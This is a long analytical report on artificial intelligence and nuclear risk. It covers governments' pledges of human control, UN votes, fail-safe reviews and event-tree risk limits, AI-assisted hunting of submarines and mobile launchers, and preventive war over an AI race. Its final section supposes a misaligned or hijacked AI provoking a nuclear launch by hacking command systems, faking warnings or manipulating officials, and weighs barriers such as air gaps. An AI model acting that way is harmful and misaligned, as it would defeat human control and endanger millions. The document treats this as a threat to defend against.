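The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists pledges of human control by all the nuclear states except Israel and North Korea, which have made none. The pledges cover different steps leading to a launch.

| Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times |
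| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |
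| China, November 2025 | People take "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| United States, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who ordered a strike because of a false AI-written summary would not have broken it. Section 1638 states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must act to carry out the President's decision. It does not address the information the President acts on.

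The joint statement of August 2022 goes furthest because it also covers actions that inform a decision. Read literally, it might require a person to control how warning data is filtered, but that depends on which actions count as "critical", and the nuclear states have not agreed on any definitions.

The American wording has since changed slightly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The US report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty drops that phrase and promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The government may intend no difference, but an otherwise automated process with one person at the end would satisfy the new wording more easily than the old.

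In its report to the same conference, Russia promises strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders and calls this approach "an immutable constant" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A "decisive role" could be compatible with Perimeter's automatic mode, since a leader would first have to issue the preliminary command. In 2024 Russia opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. That objection is reasonable, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer.

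In February 2026, India's foreign secretary said that decisions to use nuclear weapons "will remain" under human control. On 19 October, India's representative at the UN said that people "should" make such decisions, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. A committee of all member states had approved the text on 6 November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

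The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution in December, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that every nuclear state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

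Four governments that have pledged human control voted against the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which calls for it. The resolution goes further than their pledges. It covers whole nuclear command systems, including early stages that may already be heavily automated. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice, and to report on them voluntarily. It also calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government could object to any of these provisions without wanting to let a machine launch its missiles.

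General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but this one put the subject on the agenda for the session that began in September 2026. Britain and France appear less hostile to UN discussion of military AI in general than this vote might suggest. A broader resolution on that subject passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed it, but Britain and France did not.

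### Firebreaks, reviews and tests

In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the Arms Control Association proposed separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person would have to carry information from one to the other. This physical gap, or firebreak, would stop a software fault in the warning system from leading directly to a launch, and engineers could build it without knowing how the AI reaches its conclusions. It would not help if the person believed a false warning and passed it on. Kimball, the association's director, would also prohibit AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans.

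Fail-safe reviews should examine whether a person in the loop would prevent a mistaken launch. These regular, independent reviews check whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct them with AI in mind. It argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. AI, it says, could undermine all three assumptions. Reviewers could also check how often duty officers overrule the software, and whether their second source of information is independent of the first.

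A government could do some of this work before installing the software. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes measuring how often a program invents information under realistic conditions. Those tests might require classified data. Testers would have operators use the program while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the software and observe how it and its users responded. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would run the assessments.

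Testing the operators with the software is the most useful part of this plan. A program that passes every technical test could still be dangerous if its users never question it. More than 60 specialists discussed the issue at a roundtable in February 2026. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), also lists the joint performance of people and AI among the things to test. One panellist said that slow human communication can calm a crisis. If so, an assessment that counted every minute saved as a benefit would overstate the value of speed.

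### A maximum acceptable probability

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security. They want nuclear states to agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could then choose its own combination of people and machines, as long as the whole system stayed below the limit.

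The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators originally required certain safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study began to estimate those probabilities in 1975, and regulators made more use of such estimates after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 they had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation. They still required several layers of protection, because calculations can miss things.

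An event tree traces an accident from its first fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI system that generates false evidence of an attack. Backup systems might correct the error, or operators might find it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the false report could lead to a recommendation to strike. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the annual rate of accidental launch from that fault. The numbers below are invented, and the last step before launch depends on whether a leader believes the report.

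| Step | Operators have separate data | Operators see the same faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces a false report of attack | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators miss it too | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leader believes the report and orders a launch | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 20,000 a year |

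Both systems have a human in the loop, but the second is 50 times as dangerous. Even the first has ten times the risk that Saltini and Pan's example would allow. The first system's risk is also calculated by assuming that operators miss only one error in 100, whereas the West Point cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. Nuclear operators would have much more training and more than a few seconds to decide, so the cadets' error rate is not an estimate of theirs. But it suggests that a government should measure how often its operators miss errors rather than assume a rate.

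One drawback of a numerical limit is that it would allow a state to remove people altogether if it calculated that an automated launch system would stay below the limit. Saltini and Pan care about the overall risk whether or not people are in the loop, although they also favour several layers of safeguards. Because the calculations would be so uncertain, it makes more sense to use a limit alongside a ban on delegated launch than instead of one.

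### Measuring something that has never happened

No state could show from experience that its system met the limit, because 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Added together, the nine nuclear states' years of experience come to roughly 500, with no known accidental launch. If every state had the same constant rate of accidental launch, that record would rule out only rates above about 0.6% a year.

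An event tree helps because some of its steps happen often enough to test. If operators caught the error in 300 consecutive drills, that would be good evidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 such errors. But people in a drill may suspect that the alarm is false, and they know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Drills also have to include cases in which the backup systems have already failed, because the same fault may also mislead the operators.

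The tree can also omit a whole branch. A tree drawn up in 1978 might well have left out a simulated attack entering the live warning system, which happened in 1979. The record of nuclear reactors is also a reason for caution. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years and have had two very large releases, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 10,000 reactor-years, or 100 times the American benchmark, although American regulators oversaw neither plant.

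Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human behaviour and organisational culture poorly, and that states may be unable to estimate the total risk confidently or may find even the lowest achievable risk too high. The calculation could still help a government compare designs. In the invented example, giving operators separate data cuts the risk by a factor of 50, however often the AI produces false reports. An engineer can have some confidence in that comparison without knowing the true chance of an accidental launch.

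### Verifying another state's human control

Saltini and Pan say there is no simple way to verify a pledge of human control. Inspectors could watch officers turn their keys, but they could not easily rule out hidden software that bypassed the officers. Governments also have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Showing a rival how long each check takes, and which communication links it depends on, could help the rival plan a decapitating attack.

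Saltini and Pan consider broad safety goals more practical than restrictions on particular kinds of AI, which would be very hard to check. But a numerical limit would be no easier to verify, because each state would calculate its own probability from secret data and outsiders would have to trust the result. With a physical gap between the warning and launch systems, an inspector could at least look at the equipment, if a government ever allowed it.

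States could offer weaker evidence without opening their command posts. Kimball proposes that each state regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools it uses in nuclear command and how it limits the risks. A state could explain how it tests tired operators, for example, without revealing how they performed. Such reports could be false, but they would give rivals specific claims to compare with their own intelligence.

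Verification also matters less for a pledge to keep humans in control of launches than for a treaty that limits missiles. A state could gain an advantage over its rival by secretly keeping extra missiles, but if it secretly let software launch them, it would risk retaliation for a machine's mistake. Most governments therefore have their own reasons to keep people in control. However, a government that feared that a first strike would kill its leaders might accept that risk to guarantee retaliation, and a pledge that nobody can check would do little to stop it.

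## How AI could push leaders towards striking first

AI could give leaders reasons to order a nuclear first strike even if every warning were accurate and no machine had given bad advice. It could help an enemy find weapons that used to be safe from attack, or speed up a conventional war until the fighting damaged nuclear forces. A government might also fear that AI would soon give a rival a permanent advantage, and use force while it still could.

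### Why a leader might not wait

Let *q* be the chance, in a leader's view, that the enemy is about to attack. Let *S* be the damage his country will suffer if the enemy strikes first, and *F* the damage that the enemy's surviving weapons will do if he strikes first. If he waits and no attack comes, there is no damage. Striking first then looks less harmful than waiting when

*q × S > F*

If the enemy has a second-strike capability, *F* is nearly as large as *S*. With *S* at 100 units and *F* at 95, the leader would have to be more than 95% sure that an attack was coming to justify striking first. If new sensors let him destroy most of the enemy's weapons, *F* might fall to 40, and he would only have to be more than 40% sure.

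The enemy can make the same calculation. If it learns that its weapons have become easier to destroy, it has more reason to expect an attack and therefore more reason to fire first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The inequality leaves out moral and political restraint, so it overstates how readily a real leader would strike.

### Finding four submarines

In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI could end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can escape devastating retaliation. They explained their argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. To escape retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the command system that would order a counterstrike, or shoot down any missiles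 the rival managed to fire.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, but AI might help locate them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors that can detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. Underwater drones could add more data.

Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all four rises to about 66% (0.9⁴), which still leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine escapes. To be 99% sure of finding all four, the attacker would need about a 99.75% chance of finding each one.

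The searches might well not be independent. Submarines of the same class have similar hulls, reactors and propellers, so a method that works against one will probably work against the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new detection method works. If it does, the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each submarine, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. The overall chance of finding any given submarine is still 50%, but the chance of finding all four is about 33%, compared with 6% if the searches were independent. A state that keeps most of its deterrent in one class of submarine is therefore much more exposed to a single breakthrough than the average detection rate suggests.

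The attacker would also have to destroy the submarines after finding them. A weapon has to reach each submarine before it moves away, and all the attacks have to happen almost simultaneously, or the surviving crews may receive an order to fire. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each submarine and a 90% chance of sinking each one it finds, the chance of destroying all four is 43% (0.81⁴). Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, so failing to destroy even one submarine could be catastrophic.

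### What the ocean allows

Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines will remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, but modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. Better software can extract more from a weak recording, but only up to a point. Making a detector more sensitive also makes it react to more fish, ships and random noise. The range at which submarines can hear one another seems to be shrinking despite decades of improvement in sonar.

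The defender can use the same technology. Sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than across a distant ocean, so Stefanick expects them to help protect missile submarines before they become a threat to those submarines. A defender can also jam enemy sensors or fool them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion about the technologies most often expected to expose submarines. These include quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, offers a real gain in detection, and that this gain is incremental. Meanwhile, simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) indicate that changes in water temperature and salinity are reducing the range of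 acoustic detection in most areas of the North Atlantic and the western Pacific.

Others expect much faster change. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests sensors may make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim a networked detection system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, point out this would require several layers of connected sensors. Even if each submarine had only a 5% chance of surviving, at least one of the four in the example would still survive about 19% of the time.

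The evidence favours the sceptics for the next two decades, but it is stronger for American submarines than for others. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and stay closer to home, in areas that ships, aircraft and mines can defend. American attack submarines are the main threat to them, and Stefanick counts only 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

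One country has held a temporary advantage before. Winter-Levy says that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. It was never good enough to destroy them all. A similar period of vulnerability could occur within the coming century, and 20-year forecasts cannot rule it out.

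### Missiles on trucks

Russia and China also keep nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they move between hiding places in tunnels and under bridges or netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and image-recognition software can be trained on the many photographs of the launchers.

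Faster processing helps because the area where a launcher might be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it. A launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If software halved the time between the last sighting and the arrival of a warhead, the area would fall to about 700 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. In most unclassified models, the attacker covers the area with nuclear explosions, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

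The defender can undo this gain with cheap countermeasures. In the example, a truck that drove twice as fast would restore the original search area. Netting over long stretches of road would hide which part a launcher was using, and decoy trucks would give the attacker more targets to follow. The defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do any of this. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites and move launchers through the gaps in coverage, although the other side might see that as the start of a war.

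The attacker would have to find nearly all the truck-mounted launchers at once, as well as the submarines. If a state had 100 of these launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### How good is good enough?

Lalwani points out that a president might reasonably refuse to believe that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could test the claim without starting a war. She cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also make military deception more effective, offsetting some of the improvement in surveillance. Geist thinks some tracking problems may be too complex for even extremely advanced AI to solve. Winter-Levy is not sure they are that hard.

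Deception is a strong reply because the defender only has to create doubt in an attacker who needs near certainty. A state could build 50 convincing fake launchers without knowing which ones would fool the enemy's software. The decoys would work if the enemy suspected that some of its targets were fake and that it had missed some real launchers.

Missile defence could make up for a first strike that missed some weapons. If a strike destroyed 270 of an enemy's 300 warheads and defences stopped half of the remaining 30, 15 would still get through. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists regard this as a disaster that no government would choose. American policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Better sensors could make this disagreement more important but could not settle it, because it is about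 how much destruction a leader would accept.

AI is unlikely to make a large missile attack easy to stop. It could help predict trajectories and distinguish warheads from decoys, but an enemy can disguise its decoys during tests so that the software learns the wrong patterns. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

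In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects mutual vulnerability to survive even artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine it. He writes that a successful first strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours.

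The danger depends heavily on whether a rival has time to adapt. If AI improves tracking over ten years, the rival can build decoys and quieter submarines, but it may not be able to if the improvement takes only a few months. Winter-Levy adds that a rival could see new missile defences or thousands of sensors in the ocean, but outsiders would find it hard to notice better software. A state might therefore become vulnerable without knowing it. That state would have no reason to fire early, but its enemy might have a reason to strike before the state found out.

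### The dangers of protecting the weapons

AI is more likely to make governments believe that their nuclear weapons are vulnerable than to make the weapons vulnerable. Governments can't inspect a rival's software, and they could lose their deterrent if they underestimate the threat. The precautions they take can increase the risk of war even if no rival could carry out a successful first strike.

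A state that doubts its second-strike capability may build more warheads, which its rival will see as a threat. It may keep its missile trucks moving, which makes road accidents involving nuclear weapons more likely. It may reduce radio contact with its submarines so that nobody can trace the signals, but that makes a mistaken order harder to correct. It may also give junior commanders the authority to launch in case an attack cuts them off from the leadership. Winter-Levy, who thinks deterrence will probably survive, considers this arms race a serious danger in its own right.

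Fear of AI could also strengthen the case for launch on warning. A government that believes its silos, trucks and submarines might all be destroyed may no longer feel safe waiting out an attack. It could then launch in response to a false alarm that it would once have ignored. This is probably the most likely way for better tracking to contribute to a nuclear war, because it could happen even if the tracking didn't work.

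### Conventional wars that reach nuclear forces

AI can also speed up a conventional war by shortening the time between finding a target and attacking it, and conventional attacks can destroy nuclear weapons. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a general strategy for military AI, which states that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly.

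Suppose that each day of a conventional war destroys 5% of a country's remaining mobile nuclear launchers, perhaps because they look like conventional ones. The country would lose half of them in about two weeks. If faster targeting raised the daily loss to 20%, it would lose half in about three days. The enemy might not intend to disarm the country, but the country's leader would have far less time to find that out, or to negotiate a ceasefire, before his deterrent seemed to be disappearing.

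Mistakes of this kind are plausible because many weapons have both conventional and nuclear roles. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either type of warhead. Software might identify the missile correctly but be unable to determine which warhead it was carrying.

The same problem exists at sea. Stefanick describes how operations against Chinese attack submarines could threaten missile submarines in the same waters. He cites an analysis suggesting that the United States could reduce this risk by limiting its anti-submarine operations in a war, though it would give up some conventional advantage. In 1986 the US Navy openly planned to threaten Soviet missile submarines throughout a war. Its public strategy no longer emphasises this, but an enemy that remembered the older policy might assume that any loss of a missile submarine was deliberate.

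The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-assisted targeting could attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. It says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. That example is disputable. India struck an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, but it denied hitting a nuclear site, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. The strike is better evidence that conventional attacks can come close to nuclear forces than that AI is the cause.

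Command systems are also exposed to attack. Some military satellites carry both ordinary messages and nuclear orders, and early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. An enemy might attack these satellites to win a conventional battle. The country that lost them would be less able to detect a nuclear attack or order retaliation, and it could not be sure that the enemy hadn't intended this.

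### Attacks before launch

Military planners call operations that disable a missile before it leaves the ground "left of launch", because they come before the launch on a timeline running from left to right. The methods include sabotaging a missile's parts, inserting malicious software into its controls, jamming the launch order and bombing the launcher. AI could help by locating launchers or by finding flaws in software faster than people can.

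Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to damage nuclear command, and also the most uncertain. Secret access to a network usually has to last a long time to be useful, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the defender is to find it. An attacker can't test malicious software on the real network without risking discovery, so it has to practise on a copy built from incomplete information. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation, though that could still matter if the attacker needed an extra hour to find the defender's mobile launchers.

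Such operations create danger whether or not the victim discovers them. If officers find an intruder in a command network during a crisis, they may not be able to tell whether it is there to spy or to block a launch, and they can't know how many others they have missed. A leader who thinks his missiles may soon stop working has a reason to launch them before that happens.

A country that doesn't detect a cyberattack on its forces may be too confident in them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces were already compromised. Its rival would know, but could not use this knowledge to make the country back down, because once the rival revealed the weakness, the country could start to fix it.

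Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Nuclear networks are probably among the best protected, and governments can keep older equipment or separate systems as a backup. Retaliation might not depend on the network at all, since British submarines carry letters of last resort and Russia has its Perimeter system. For a leader considering a first strike, a cyberattack is therefore a poor substitute for destroying the weapons themselves.

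### Does AI make missiles faster?

Discussions of AI and nuclear risk often include hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre in flight. These weapons could shorten the time leaders have to decide, but speed isn't the main reason, because ordinary intercontinental missiles already travel at about 20 times the speed of sound.

Radar detects a glide vehicle later than a ballistic missile because the glider flies lower. A long-range ballistic missile rises more than 1,000 kilometres, and at that height ground radar can detect it from about 3,400 kilometres away. A glider approaching at a height of 40 kilometres stays below the radar's horizon until it is about 700 kilometres away. If both travelled at 5 kilometres a second, radar would give about 11 minutes' warning of the missile and just over two minutes' warning of the glider. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that launched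 the glider, but officers would have to wait much longer for radar evidence. They would also have trouble predicting the glider's target because it can turn.

AI has had little to do with the development of hypersonic weapons. Engineers built manoeuvring warheads decades before modern machine learning, and the United States deployed one on the Pershing II missile in 1983. Hypersonic gliders depend mostly on rocket motors, aerodynamics and materials that can withstand extreme heat. AI may help to design them, or to guide them when an enemy jams navigation signals, but governments would have them without it. If hypersonic weapons give leaders less time to decide, very little of the resulting nuclear risk should therefore be attributed to AI.

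Gliders can also make the country that has them feel safer. They are harder to intercept, so the country can be more confident that its retaliation would get through an enemy's missile defences. That reduces the pressure on it to fire first, even though gliders give the other side less warning.

### Fear of losing the AI race

Advanced AI could itself become a reason for war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. That state could gain an overwhelming conventional advantage while its rivals' nuclear weapons still deterred it. Or it could gain what they call a "strategic monopoly", in which it could find every submarine or stop every missile, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

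A rival that saw this coming might act before it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to sabotage the leading AI project, at first with secret cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In their view, the threat of sabotage could keep the peace because no state would seek a monopoly if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of them to avoid misunderstandings.

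*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that the central threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

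The objection about targets is a good reason to doubt that the threat would prevent a race, but it offers less reassurance about nuclear war. If conventional weapons could not stop a rival, a leader convinced that he had to stop it would be left with a nuclear attack or a nuclear threat. A limited strike on a few data centres could also start a conventional war between nuclear powers, which would put submarines, launchers and satellites at risk.

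Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a state might go to war either to deny a rival the benefits of AGI or to secure them for itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think a preventive attack is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because the state would make it while it was vulnerable and could break it once it no longer was.

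History gives some support to both sides of the argument. States have fought preventive wars against rising rivals, and the United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack the programme, nor did it attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Attacks on AI infrastructure have already happened. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

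Nuclear weapons also weaken the motive for preventive war. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. A country that trusted its own second-strike capability could tolerate a rival with far better AI. A preventive war over AI is therefore most likely if leaders believe AI will soon make their nuclear weapons useless. The evidence on submarines and mobile launchers suggests they would probably be wrong, at least in the next two decades.

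### Would leaders believe it in time?

A leader deciding whether to attack would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against the benefit of stopping a rival. Let *b* be the chance, in his view, that the rival will gain a permanent advantage if he does nothing, and *s* the chance that an attack will prevent it. Let *r* be the chance that the attack will lead to nuclear war. If he thinks nuclear war and permanent domination are equally bad, he will attack when

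*b × s > r*

These figures are invented, and they would change as the race went on. Early on, an attack might work, but few leaders would see a reason for one. Later, the advantage might be obvious, but by then the rival could have copied its AI to many places or used it to build better defences.

| Stage of the race | Belief that the rival will gain a permanent advantage | Chance that an attack would prevent it | Highest risk of nuclear war the leader would accept |
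|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Late | 80% | 10% | 8% |

In this example the danger is greatest in the middle, when the leader is still more likely to be wrong than right about the rival's future advantage. If he considered nuclear war ten times as bad as losing the race, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large. Winter-Levy thinks leaders do see nuclear war as worse, because they know what it would look like and can only guess at life under a rival's AGI.

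Rendall and colleagues think most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They consider this dismissal dangerous in other ways, but think it makes preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as training software. They expect this to change if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, they argue, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

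Politicians' public statements about AI are hard to interpret. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a leader can say this to promote American industry without believing that the loser will be helpless for ever. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

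Stokes recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, with strikes on data centres among the options to consider. He recommends this even though he argues that AGI would not automatically give a country dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. The exercise might persuade officials that an attack would fail, but if Chinese leaders learned of it, they would have more reason to expect an attack.

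### An advantage that nobody can measure

Leaders might also misjudge who was ahead in AI. Satellites can count missile silos but can't measure how capable an AI system is, and developers' tests are often unreliable. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could each enter a war expecting to win.

For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and each would lose 15 in a conventional war. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 35 to each (50 − 15), so an equal split leaves both better off. If each believes that its AI gives it a 70% chance of winning, each expects 55 from fighting (70 − 15), and no division of 100 can give both that much. Nuclear war would be so destructive that optimism about winning one could hardly have this effect. But the states might start a conventional war believing it would stay conventional.

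In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies mostly in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate, so getting through it faster could make the world more stable. Winter-Levy's argument about adaptation suggests the opposite, because faster progress in AI gives a rival less time to protect its nuclear weapons. Kreps is right that a shorter period offers fewer occasions for a mistake, but each one would be more dangerous if one side's deterrent were becoming obsolete. Governments would also have less time to agree on limits or learn what the other side could do. Miles Brundage, also in the volume, warns that fast and unrestrained competition could end in violent conflict.

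Governments can reduce the fear without settling this dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a state that openly holds back may lower the pressure on both. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help in a crisis if one side feared the other was near a sudden breakthrough and the other was willing to let it check.

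The AI race could also lead to war without anyone attacking a data centre. Many of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues expect the race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. In such a war, American attack submarines would probably operate close to the waters where China keeps its missile submarines.

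## AI systems acting without authorisation

An AI system could also try to cause a nuclear launch that nobody with authority wanted. It might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, or it might be following the instructions of a hostile group that had built or hijacked it. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately provokes between two nuclear states. Strategists usually picture the third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group that expects to gain from the war. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear analyst Panda (2026) suggests that an AI acting for itself could be the third party, and calls this a plausible near-term problem.

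### Breaking in, faking evidence and persuading people

An AI could break into the systems that send or carry out a launch order. It could also corrupt the information that leaders receive, for example by making a warning system report missiles that don't exist. Or it could manipulate people directly, by impersonating an official or slowly convincing advisers that an enemy was about to attack.

Human hackers already pose similar dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* describes how an anonymous intruder in a Russian or American command system could set off an unintended series of reactions. Hackers could also fake a warning of attack, or attack communications and leave a government unsure whether it still controlled its weapons. AI could make such attacks cheaper and faster, and a misaligned AI could attempt them without a human attacker.

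### The barriers to an unauthorised launch

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so an AI on the internet can't send it commands directly. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop proposed air gaps to stop AI agents from spreading between systems. Those with government experience added that much military equipment is extremely outdated, which makes adding AI difficult. Old equipment would also hinder an AI intruder. A launch computer built decades ago could not run a modern language model, so the AI would have to run elsewhere and get its commands across the air gap.

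Isolating a system from the internet sometimes fails to protect it. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant whose control systems had no internet connection. But breaking a machine is easier than making it complete a long procedure correctly. Isolation and age may also protect nuclear systems less in future, because governments are replacing old components with digital ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a GAO finding that nearly all the weapons the Pentagon was developing had cyber vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions. The finding covers weapons of every kind and does not show that an intruder could use such a flaw to launch a nuclear missile.

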